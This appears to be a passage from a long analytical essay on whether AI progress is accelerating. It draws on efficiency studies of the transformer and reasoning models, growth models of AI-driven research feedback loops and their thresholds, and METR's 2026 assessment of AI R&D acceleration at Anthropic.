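Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, reach a different conclusion about the years since the transformer. They chose one published recipe for building models and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on the combinations with up to 10^19 operations. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newest data improved efficiency by 12.0x over the oldest, while the newest recipe improved it by 3.7x. With both, efficiency rose by 57% a year, or about 15x over the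 six years, well short of the 44x that multiplying the two gains would predict.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Patel and Han's oldest recipe is GPT-2, which is already a transformer, so their study begins after the largest gain in the other study. Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on a single dataset, so they could not measure the benefit of choosing better data. Both studies find modest gains from later changes to the transformer. Together they suggest one large invention followed by years of work on scraping, sorting and filtering text.

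This later work fits the trend account well, but it may matter less for the biggest models. Patel and Han point out that poor text harms small models more than large ones, because small models have less capacity to spare. They also think efficiency is the wrong measure of what model research achieved, because much of that research kept ever larger training runs from breaking down, which let developers use more compute.

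### What the transformer implies for forecasts

The trend account was right that forecasters could extend the curve of training efficiency without knowing its cause, at least while compute kept growing, but it was less accurate about the cause. If the reconstruction is roughly correct, most of the measured gain in model design came from one idea and a growing supply of chips. A forecaster who expects efficiency to keep rising after compute levels off, because researchers have always found new methods, may be relying on a pattern that never existed.

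Gundlach and colleagues found that one idea, the transformer, outweighed everything else they tested, which gives the breakthrough account some support. But the transformer did little without large amounts of compute. At 10^16 operations, they estimate that all the methods since 2012 together gave a gain of perhaps 20x, less than the 32x that Moore's law provides in ten years. The transformer was probably necessary for the progress that followed, unless researchers would have found a substitute. It was far from sufficient, however, and no takeoff followed its discovery.

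Scale dependence also makes the next important idea hard to recognise. A method that will matter a great deal at large scale may show little benefit in a small experiment, or even perform worse there than the method it will replace. Researchers with too little compute might therefore discard it.

More compute can also make such ideas easier to find. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had yet discovered the transformer. In 2026, even a clumsy version might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000, and researchers would almost certainly notice. A later discovery would also have brought a much larger jump. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, discovering the transformer in 2023 would have brought a gain of about 1,300x at once, 17 times the gain in 2017. So the next jump could be larger than the modest one in 2017 if developers have already built the hardware to exploit it.

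### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had recently sped up and examined the shape of any change. It used four metrics: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on the coding test WeirdML V2.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each metric. Three used straight lines: a single line, a line that could bend once, and separate lines for reasoning models and all others, which could differ in both level and slope. The other five were curves that steepen over time, the most extreme being a hyperbola. Because Epoch AI took the logarithm of the time horizon first, a straight line on that metric means exponential growth.

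Epoch AI judged the candidate curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them, because a flexible curve can always fit old data well. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and compared the curve's predictions with later models. It then added the next model and fitted the curves again, repeating this to the end of the record. The main score was the average prediction error over the following six months. Epoch AI also tried four ways of selecting the data, such as using only record-setting models, and reached similar conclusions.

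On three of the four metrics, there was strong evidence that progress had accelerated rather than followed a single straight line. Across these three, a pair of lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth metric, WeirdML V2, a single straight line fit best, so there was no sign of acceleration.

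The result is less decisive about the shape of the trend, because on any one metric several of the steepening curves predicted about as well as the pair of lines. The difference matters for a singularity because a hyperbola describes an acceleration that has only begun, rather than the single completed change described by a pair of lines.

In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the ECI trend line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year, and the line for other models rises by 6. The reasoning line was already 4.7 points higher in September 2024, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace. Since then, the faster growth has added much more than that initial jump. If the old trend had continued, it would have reached about 144 points in June 2026. The best model that month scored 162.5, almost three years ahead of the old trend.

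### Whether reasoning models caused it

The most obvious objection is that the speedup probably began before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Epoch AI had earlier fitted a line with one bend to the 17 models that set ECI records between December 2021 and December 2025. The rate rose from about 8 points a year to 15, and the best estimate for the bend was 8 April 2024, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024.

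The April bend is weaker evidence against reasoning models as the cause than it looks, because Epoch AI's method required the two parts of the line to meet. If progress jumped in September 2024 and then became faster, a line that can bend but not jump has to bend before then to reach the higher level in time. In the September 2026 data, for example, the separate lines cross in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model existed. So this method should find a bend around April even if reasoning models caused the whole change. On METR's time horizon, Epoch AI found a bend in October 2024.

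The scores of non-reasoning models are a better reason for doubt. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the best model almost a year later, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5. A year after that, GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI does not class as a reasoning model, scored 137.6. The best non-reasoning score rose about 11 points in that year, nearly as fast as reasoning models improve. A single line with a slope of 6 doesn't show this change of pace. The early scores are uncertain (the 90% interval for GPT-4 is 121 to 130), so the flat first year could partly be noise. Even so, something seems to have sped up progress in models that answer without reasoning first.

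Within a few months, developers began using more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, and letting models use more compute while answering. Epoch AI says its two groups of models do not separate these changes cleanly. The groups also influence each other, since a developer can train an ordinary model on the output of a reasoning model. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with its V3 model.

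If reinforcement learning was the real cause, its effect may have been most visible in reasoning models. This would still be a change of method and not just more of the same inputs, but it would be harder to call one invention. The later data cannot show which was the cause, because Epoch AI classes every model after February 2025 as a reasoning model. The steeper line therefore also reflects the effects of everything else that has changed since then, from larger data centres to any help AI systems gave with the research.

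### What reasoning training was worth

Epoch AI also estimated how much compute the new training replaced. It fitted an S-shaped curve relating training compute to benchmark score for OpenAI's earlier GPT models. It then used the curve to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match o1, and divided this by the compute used to train GPT-4o, the model o1 was probably built on. The result was about 9x on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Across benchmarks and models, the estimates ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central value of around 10x.

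A similar comparison between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave about the same result, assuming that the newer model is the older one plus reasoning training. Epoch AI could also separate the effect of the training from the effect of longer thinking, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet works with or without extended thinking. The two contributed about equally, or roughly 3x each if the total is 10x.

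Part of this gain came from using more compute to produce each answer, rather than from greater efficiency. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more compute to train, but they took much more to run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times more text with extended thinking than without it.

The 10x figure fits the size of the jump on the ECI. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year and methods improve 2.8-fold, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the combined effect is like increasing compute 11.6-fold each year. A tenfold gain then equals about eleven months of progress, close to the nine-month jump between the two ECI lines. Both numbers are rough, so the agreement may partly be luck.

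A single tenfold gain does not explain why progress has stayed faster since. The benefit of reasoning training would have to keep growing, perhaps because developers apply more of it each year or because it works better on bigger models. Forethought thinks the effect of model size is a likely reason. Reinforcement learning can only reward successes, so a model learns nothing from problems it never solves. Some studies also find that small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. Gundlach and colleagues measured how the transformer's gain changes with compute, but nobody has done this for reasoning training.

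Epoch AI suggested in 2025 that reasoning training was plausibly a bigger advance than the transformer, at least on the benchmarks it studied. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of the transformer's gain, 77x at the scale of 2017 and far more at later scales, makes this doubtful. The comparison is loose, though, because Epoch looked at benchmark scores and Gundlach and colleagues looked at text prediction.

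### Faster progress on tasks with checkable answers

The acceleration may also be narrower than it appears from the ECI. The three metrics on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. This makes these tasks well suited to reinforcement learning, and companies have worked hard on them.

WeirdML V2 is also a coding test, but it gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Progress there did not speed up, and Epoch AI suggests this is because developers had not trained their models for such conditions. However, the index includes only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

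Gains from reasoning were uneven on other tests too. Epoch AI found little benefit on a creative writing benchmark or on GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photo was taken. OpenAI reportedly found o1-preview little better than GPT-4o at personal writing.

But only about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no gain, and on most of the others reasoning models scored more than five percentage points higher. Several reasoning models outscored GPT-4.5 even on AidanBench, which asks for creative answers to open-ended questions. The benefit therefore extends beyond mathematics and code, though probably less far than these results suggest, because benchmarks generally favour questions with definite answers.

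If checkable tasks explain the speed-up, its importance for a singularity depends on how much of AI research is checkable. Much of that research is programming, which is checkable. Choosing which experiment to run is much harder to check, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good.

### What reasoning models imply for forecasts

A forecaster who in 2024 projected the ECI of non-reasoning models forward at 6 points a year would have been 19 points too low by June 2026. One who extrapolated from only the nearly flat year before March 2024 would have been even further off. Defenders of the trend account can answer that the new pace has also been steady, and that someone who waited a year and drew a new line would have done well. But this method detects a change only after it has happened, so it gives no warning of the next one.

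Astral Codex Ten argued that new methods mostly let an old trend continue, but the trend on the ECI became more than twice as steep. Reasoning models, or the training behind them, are therefore better evidence for the breakthrough account than the transformer is. They also show that an important idea can look ordinary, since developers kept their existing language models and trained them in a new way, mostly with existing techniques. Byrnes and LeCun expect the decisive idea to replace language models, but this one made them more useful.

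Even so, the breakthrough account needs a larger effect than either invention has had. Doubling the slope of the ECI once makes progress faster but still steady, so AI can pass human ability sooner without any further acceleration. For progress to keep accelerating, new ideas of this size would have to come more and more often, or one of them would have to make each advance in AI speed up the next.

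## AI research done by AI as the driving mechanism

In the feedback account, AI systems do research that leads to better algorithms, and those algorithms produce better AI systems, which can do still more research. Each step is plausible, and AI systems already do some of this work. The dispute is about how much each round adds to the next and how long a round takes.

An improvement to AI research starts a feedback loop only if it leads to further improvements. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagines a friend who earns $100,000 a year and buys one bond that pays $500 a year. The friend has used his earnings to raise his earnings, but his total still grows linearly, only slightly faster. It would grow exponentially if he kept reinvesting what he earned. Similarly, a programming tool that makes researchers 20% faster raises the pace of progress only once, unless the faster progress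 leads to a better tool, which in turn leads to another.

### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers gave a more careful version of Good's argument in his 2010 paper *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*. He argued that people will build AI roughly as intelligent as humans, that this will lead to AI more intelligent than any person, and that repeating the step will lead to AI far more intelligent than that.

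The argument works only if people build the first human-level AI by an extendible method, meaning one they can improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible, because parents can't refine the process to get ever more intelligent children. Copying a brain into software without understanding how the brain works might have the same limitation. Deep learning has been extendible so far, since developers have repeatedly improved it and got better systems.

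An extendible method leads to better AI but not necessarily to an intelligence explosion. Chalmers's argument for an explosion also relies on his proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every AI can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. That takes about four years if a generation lasts a month, and about half a century if it lasts a year.

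In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) finds the evidence for this thesis thin. He points out that Chalmers supports it with a single comparison, in which Alan Turing differed relatively little from an average person in design ability, yet designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this case comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns hold up over many rounds of improvement. He also objects that the comparison treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing, although some of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing such machines. Both objections are sound, and they leave the thesis without support, though they don't refute it.

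### The threshold for a self-sustaining loop

Economists replace the proportionality thesis with quantities that people can try to measure. Their usual starting point is a model of research that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ sets how productive researchers are. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work. At λ = 0.6, for example, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 52%. The exponent β, which is above zero, reflects ideas becoming harder to find as technology advances. With a constant number of researchers, technology grows more slowly than exponentially, so steady exponential growth requires ever more researchers.

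AI can supply them. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how recent models get an explosion out of Jones's equation. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, measured as the research labour it supplies per unit of compute, and let C be the compute that runs AI researchers. If AI does all the research, then L = CA, and

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With compute held fixed, this is the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic when p > 1, that is, when λ > β.

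The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research (r), is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. (If labour grows at a steady rate g, efficiency settles at a growth rate of gλ/β, because only at that rate do the additional researchers exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.) Hyperbolic growth therefore occurs when r > 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, describe this as getting out more than you put in. Doubling research effort then more than doubles the efficiency of AI, which in turn more than doubles research effort again.

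The table compares a loop above the threshold with one below it. In both cases λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research (r) | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Growth exponent (p) | 1.1 | 0.85 |
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 7% shorter | 11% longer |
| Time for the first ten doublings | 7.5 years | 16.7 years |
| Time for the eleventh doubling | 6 months | 34 months |
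| Date of infinite efficiency | After 15 years | Never |

Even above the threshold, the acceleration can be gentle, because it depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, r is still 1.2, but each doubling is only about 3% shorter than the last. So an estimate of r alone can show that a loop would sustain itself, but not that takeoff would be fast.

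Below the threshold, AI still helps with research, but each doubling takes longer unless the supply of compute keeps growing. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, calls this a "software fizzle". According to *the ai explosion might never happen*, which quotes him, he thinks there is about a 65% chance that better software alone will instead make progress accelerate, though not indefinitely.

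Ord points out that this approach leaves out gains in intelligence. Because A measures efficiency, the equation describes a growing workforce of AI researchers, none of them more intelligent than the first. He treats the equation as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

### Why AI must become both more capable and cheaper to run

Counting workers also has the opposite problem, because it assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that, in the standard model, a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

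Tadepalli avoids this by dividing research into tasks. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a unit of compute does on those tasks. The supply of compute and the number of human researchers stay fixed.

Efficiency and capability improvements can't substitute for each other. If only efficiency improves, AI does the tasks it can already do with less and less compute, but people still have to do the rest, and their work eventually limits progress. AI that improves only in capability can do nearly every task, but the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less compute. Efficiency and capability each have their own returns to research. Both returns have to be above 1, and the lower one determines long-run growth.

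Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research labour. He puts efficiency growth at 0.92 a year and labour growth at 0.86, on a logarithmic scale where 0.69 means doubling every year. The labour figure reflects very rapid hiring, with OpenAI's staff having grown about 2.3-fold a year. The ratio is 1.07, so each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain required.

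Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon instead, and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. He estimates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still had to do. He counts only 46% of the horizon's growth, the part an earlier study attributes to better software rather than more compute.

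He then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges that cover the published evidence.

| | Best estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both at once | | | 49% |

Efficiency alone fell short in 37% of the simulations, capability alone in 7%, and both in another 7%. Tadepalli warns that the remaining 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. The simulations mainly show that present data cannot be used to determine whether AI research is above or below the threshold. They provide somewhat better evidence that efficiency is the main obstacle, since it had lower returns than capability in 80% of them.

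The growth rate of efficiency is also the largest source of uncertainty. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but one occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli combines four estimates of this rate. One is based on the falling price of running open models at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond. Excluding gains from better hardware, it implies that efficiency improves 3.2-fold each year. Used alone, this estimate would give efficiency returns of 1.36.

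The lowest of the four estimates comes from Gundlach and colleagues' experiments and counts only the gains that do not depend on scale. These were about 2.6-fold from 2012 to 2023, which alone would give returns of about 0.1. Tadepalli's model holds compute fixed, so scale-dependent gains stop growing, and the higher estimates may therefore overstate what AI researchers could achieve. But 0.1 is probably too low, because it leaves out the part of the historical gain that Gundlach and colleagues could not explain. It also reflects the efficiency of training AI, whereas the model depends on the efficiency of running it.

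The model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, which makes an explosion look easier than it may be. It assumes that AI never takes over all research, and an AI that chooses research directions better than any person counts only as more efficient. Those simplifications probably make an explosion look harder. Task length is also a weak measure of AI's research ability, because choosing the next experiment may take an expert ten minutes and still be beyond an AI that can write software for a whole day.

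### How long each generation takes

In the equations so far, every small improvement immediately helps with the next one. In practice, it helps only after a new system has been designed, trained and tested. Ord calls the time one cycle of this loop takes the "generation time" and shows that it changes which kinds of growth are possible.

If every generation of AI takes the same time, ability cannot become infinite by any finite date, because only a finite number of generations fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. Suppose ability starts at 1 and each six-month generation adds the square of present ability. Ability then goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and reaches about 3.3 million after two and a half years. This growth is faster than any exponential. In the continuous equation with the same numbers, ability becomes infinite after six months, when ability in the step-by-step version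 has only doubled.

A vertical asymptote requires successive generations to shorten fast enough that their total length is finite. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If AI researchers run on the chips they improve and take two years to double the chips' speed, the second doubling takes one year and the third takes six months. Infinitely many doublings then fit into four years. But if successive generations last one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit and no asymptote appears.

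Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can shrink towards zero. Some improvements, such as adjusting the software around a model, take seconds, but others take months of training or years of work on chip manufacturing. He therefore thinks that growth in an explosion might speed up while AI shortened the generations, settle into a much faster exponential when they could shorten no further, and finally level off.

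The speed of growth also depends on generation time, as it does in a nuclear pile. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* describes the first pile, built in Chicago in 1942, which had a multiplication factor of 1.0006. Its reaction doubled every two minutes because it depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that emerged with a delay. Without that delay, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same multiplication factor.

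Even a continuous loop can grow faster than any exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. Ord's example is dA/dt = A log A, which produces double exponential growth, as Kurzweil's assumptions do. This could happen if each researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers. A post from Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, covers a much weaker case, in which intelligence improves at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, so growth is barely faster than linear. The author finds it plausible that designing machines has steeply diminishing returns of this kind, as playing chess does.

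These curves could all look alike over a short stretch, so measuring r for a few years cannot show whether an explosion will continue. Even the absence of an asymptote is not much reassurance. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence. He doubts that AI would then improve at an accelerating rate for long enough to become far more intelligent than people, and thinks such an extraordinary claim needs much better evidence than its defenders have offered.

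His main reason is that ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. In semiconductors, research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves.

Thorstad is right about that, but the growth model already includes the effect as β. His semiconductor example suggests that β need not exceed λ, which is the condition that matters. If Moore's law kept its pace while productivity fell 18-fold, research effort must have risen 18-fold, or just over four doublings. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts per chip doubled about 21 times in the same period, so each doubling of effort produced roughly five doublings of output, well above the threshold of 1. Productivity can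 therefore fall sharply in a field whose returns are still high enough for a feedback loop. However, this figure describes the past, and Thorstad's point that returns may fall over many further rounds still stands.

Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing has brought at best linear gains in performance, such as in chess ratings and weather forecasting. The best chips have 33 million times as many transistors as in 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. Ord's discussion of measurement weakens this argument. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating means an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The loop through efficiency avoids the problem because it requires measuring research labour rather than intelligence, though it then produces only more of the same labour.

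Bottlenecks are a more serious difficulty. Thorstad observes that if nine-tenths of a process speeds up and the rest cannot, the whole can become at most ten times faster. In Tadepalli's model, the equivalent ceiling on research output is

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here L is human research labour, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how well more work on one task makes up for less on another. If AI can do nine-tenths of the tasks and σ is zero, meaning no task can make up for another, the ceiling is ten times what people could do alone, as in Thorstad's example. If σ is instead 0.61, the value Tadepalli prefers, the ceiling is about 370 times.

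The ceiling also rises as AI takes over more tasks. Thorstad's argument is decisive if some fixed part of research can never be automated, but much weaker if that part keeps shrinking, as Tadepalli assumes.

Compute for experiments may be the most important bottleneck in AI research. If it stayed fixed, a hundred thousand AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for results. If progress also depends equally on research labour and experiments, L^λ in the growth equation becomes L^(λ/2), and the effective returns of the loop with returns of 1.2 in the earlier table fall to 0.6.

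The usual answer is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If each efficiency improvement lets researchers run proportionately more experiments on the same chips, returns go back to 1.2. But this works only for experiments on small models, which can fail to show the value of a method that depends on scale. Tadepalli, Whitfill and Wu (2025) found that the evidence is compatible with anything from labour being a good substitute for compute to labour being useless without more compute.

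In *The economics of recursive self-improvement*, Tom Cunningham and fellow economists (2026) also separate capability from efficiency, but they avoid some of these assumptions by measuring the loop more directly. By Tadepalli's account, they concentrate on measuring how strongly one overall quantity responds to another, without deriving the response from a detailed model of tasks. Their method makes less use of historical data, but those data come from a period when people did nearly all the research and compute grew every year. Measuring today's loop directly could therefore be the better approach if AI companies release enough information.

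### Why estimates of the loop's strength disagree

In September 2026, Naam estimated that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI systems to eventually do research autonomously but still face diminishing returns at every step. He thinks runaway growth probably requires a major conceptual breakthrough.

If the strength of the loop is proportional to r, Naam's estimate implies returns between 0.1 and 0.2. Most published estimates are much higher. Tadepalli collects central estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.9 for language models. But the lowest of his own efficiency estimates implies returns of about 0.1, so someone could accept the rest of his model and still reach a conclusion close to Naam's. The choice between the low and high estimates depends largely on how much of the past gain in efficiency would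 have happened without more compute.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an intelligence explosion is likely. Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports their finding that AI progress has sped up but each unit of it has cost more than the last. A model with β above zero predicts this rising cost whether or not the loop is strong enough to produce an explosion, so the cost alone doesn't show whether one is likely.

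Another disagreement is over how much parallel work helps. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that more agents solve many problems faster but help little with the hardest ones. In the growth equation, this means a low λ. Multiplying the number of researchers by a million makes progress about 4,000 times faster if λ is 0.6, but only about 16 times faster if λ is 0.2. If β is 0.5, the lower λ also reduces r from 1.2 to 0.4.

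Estimates of r from human research could therefore be too high for AI. A thousand copies of one model may all miss the same thing, which is less likely with a thousand people who have different training and habits. But developers could avoid duplication by using some of the extra efficiency to make each copy run faster. Many tasks in AI research also divide easily, such as testing hundreds of small changes to a training method. Naam acknowledges that there is less experimental data than he would like. His evidence applies better to hard problems that need one new idea than to the long series of small improvements that the feedback account relies on.

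According to Smith's summary, Naam also argued that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating yet. *Iron Makes Iron* reports that METR has since concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast by October 2026 as it had before.

### How ordinary trends could start the loop

The same equation shows how the loop could start without any single new idea. Suppose that people and AI systems do research together and that their labour is interchangeable. Total research labour is then L = H + CA, where H is the human contribution. If s is the AI share of the total, a 1% improvement in efficiency raises total labour by s%, and the growth exponent becomes

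p = 1 + sλ − β

This passes 1 when s exceeds β/λ, which is 1/r. The loop becomes self-sustaining once AI supplies more than 83% of research labour if r is 1.2, or more than half if r is 2.

AI can reach that share through existing trends in compute and algorithms. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) use these trends to calculate that the world's AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than human cognitive labour.

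For example, suppose AI research labour starts at 1% of human research labour and grows tenfold every year while human labour stays constant. The table uses λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5. Its last column shows what the loop's growth exponent would be if compute stopped growing that year.

| Year | AI labour relative to human labour | AI share of the total | Growth exponent (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.51 |
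| 1 | 0.1 | 9% | 0.55 |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 10 | 91% | 1.05 |
| 4 | 100 | 99% | 1.09 |

AI labour grows at the same rate throughout, and no new idea arrives in year 3, when the exponent passes 1. Yet before that point progress would slow without more compute, and afterwards it would keep accelerating on existing chips. In the same way, an ordinary portion of fuel can make the nuclear pile critical. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* similarly expects that AI research will not be automated in one recognisable event.

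Assuming that human and AI labour are interchangeable may make the threshold look easier to reach than it is. If research consists of tasks that are all necessary, AI supplying 91% of the labour is not enough while people are still needed for the other 9%. AI would then have to keep taking over the remaining tasks, including those that take longest to automate.

If r is below 1, the software loop cannot sustain itself, because AI would have to supply more than 100% of the labour. More compute would still speed up progress, but it would not remove this limit. Someone would have to find a method that raised the returns, which is the kind of breakthrough Naam has in mind. In that case, the breakthrough and feedback accounts would both be partly right.

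Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes two wider feedback loops, in which AI also improves the design of chips and eventually their production. These loops also increase the supply of compute, so they could sustain themselves even if better software alone could not. The high returns to hardware research in the history of Moore's law make this plausible. But engineers have to build new factories and equipment before they can use many of the improvements, so each round would take much longer than a round of software research.

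## Measured acceleration since late 2025

In August 2026 Anthropic gave METR unusually wide access to its internal records to judge whether AI was speeding up AI research at the company. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Published measurements support the estimate of speed but can be interpreted in several ways. The estimate of AI's share is largely the judgment of people who saw non-public evidence.

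### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time people working inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

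The data included scores for three unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says that their training runs finished between July and October. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not get unrestricted access to these models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

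Anthropic also had the right to redact any non-public information. METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of the conclusions and defended the redactions in a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster too. That is a sensible reason, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking some of the most important steps.

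METR's team had seen everything, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements among its members. Most of the staff who worked on the project think the pace doubled.

The result goes against what METR would have expected. In a text that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, METR explains that research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing compute, so a marked acceleration would probably require some other input to grow remarkably fast. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

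### How METR measured the pace

METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, to compare how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since then, so Anthropic made about as much progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

| Way of estimating | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from AECI | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
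| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| Anthropic's estimate in the system card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7x |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2x, but 1.3x or 3x would not surprise it |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty within one method of fitting the data, so the range across methods extends lower. At the earlier pace, Anthropic's progress in the past year would have taken about 16 months if the true figure is 1.3, or three years if it is 3.

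The measured speed-up also depends on the baseline, and METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal rate for that period would have been 25% higher, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to 1.5. The index also favours tasks with checkable answers, so it may exaggerate how much faster the models are improving at other work. However, METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and that AECI had sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects.

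Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the company's recent gain look too large. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers, which would distort a comparison between companies. The published data don't settle which explanation is right.

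### Why the best public scores rose steadily

The best ECI score across all developers has risen at a steady rate since a speed-up in 2024 that Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, with no second acceleration visible in late 2025. This is compatible with a doubling at Anthropic, because a company that starts behind the leader can improve faster for some time without changing the top score, and unreleased models don't affect the score at all. But the steady rate is evidence against a similar acceleration across the whole industry.

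The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, attributes the 2024 speed-up to OpenAI's models, which set most of the records at the time. Anthropic's models did not speed up in 2024, but their pace roughly doubled in late 2025, a change visible even in the public ECI. Each company sped up once, and the new training methods behind reasoning models may simply have had their full effect at Anthropic a year later than at OpenAI.

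This explanation fits OpenAI's results better than one based on AI tools. OpenAI also has coding agents (AI systems that write and test software by themselves), so if such agents had doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI would probably have sped up again at about the same time. The steady top score shows no sign of this, at least in OpenAI's public models.

METR partly agrees about the start of the acceleration, because it thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025. It claims only that AI accounts for most of the speed-up that remained in October 2026. A new training method could have raised the pace first, and AI assistance could have kept it high as the method's benefits ran out. The public scores fit both this account and nostalgebraist's simpler one.

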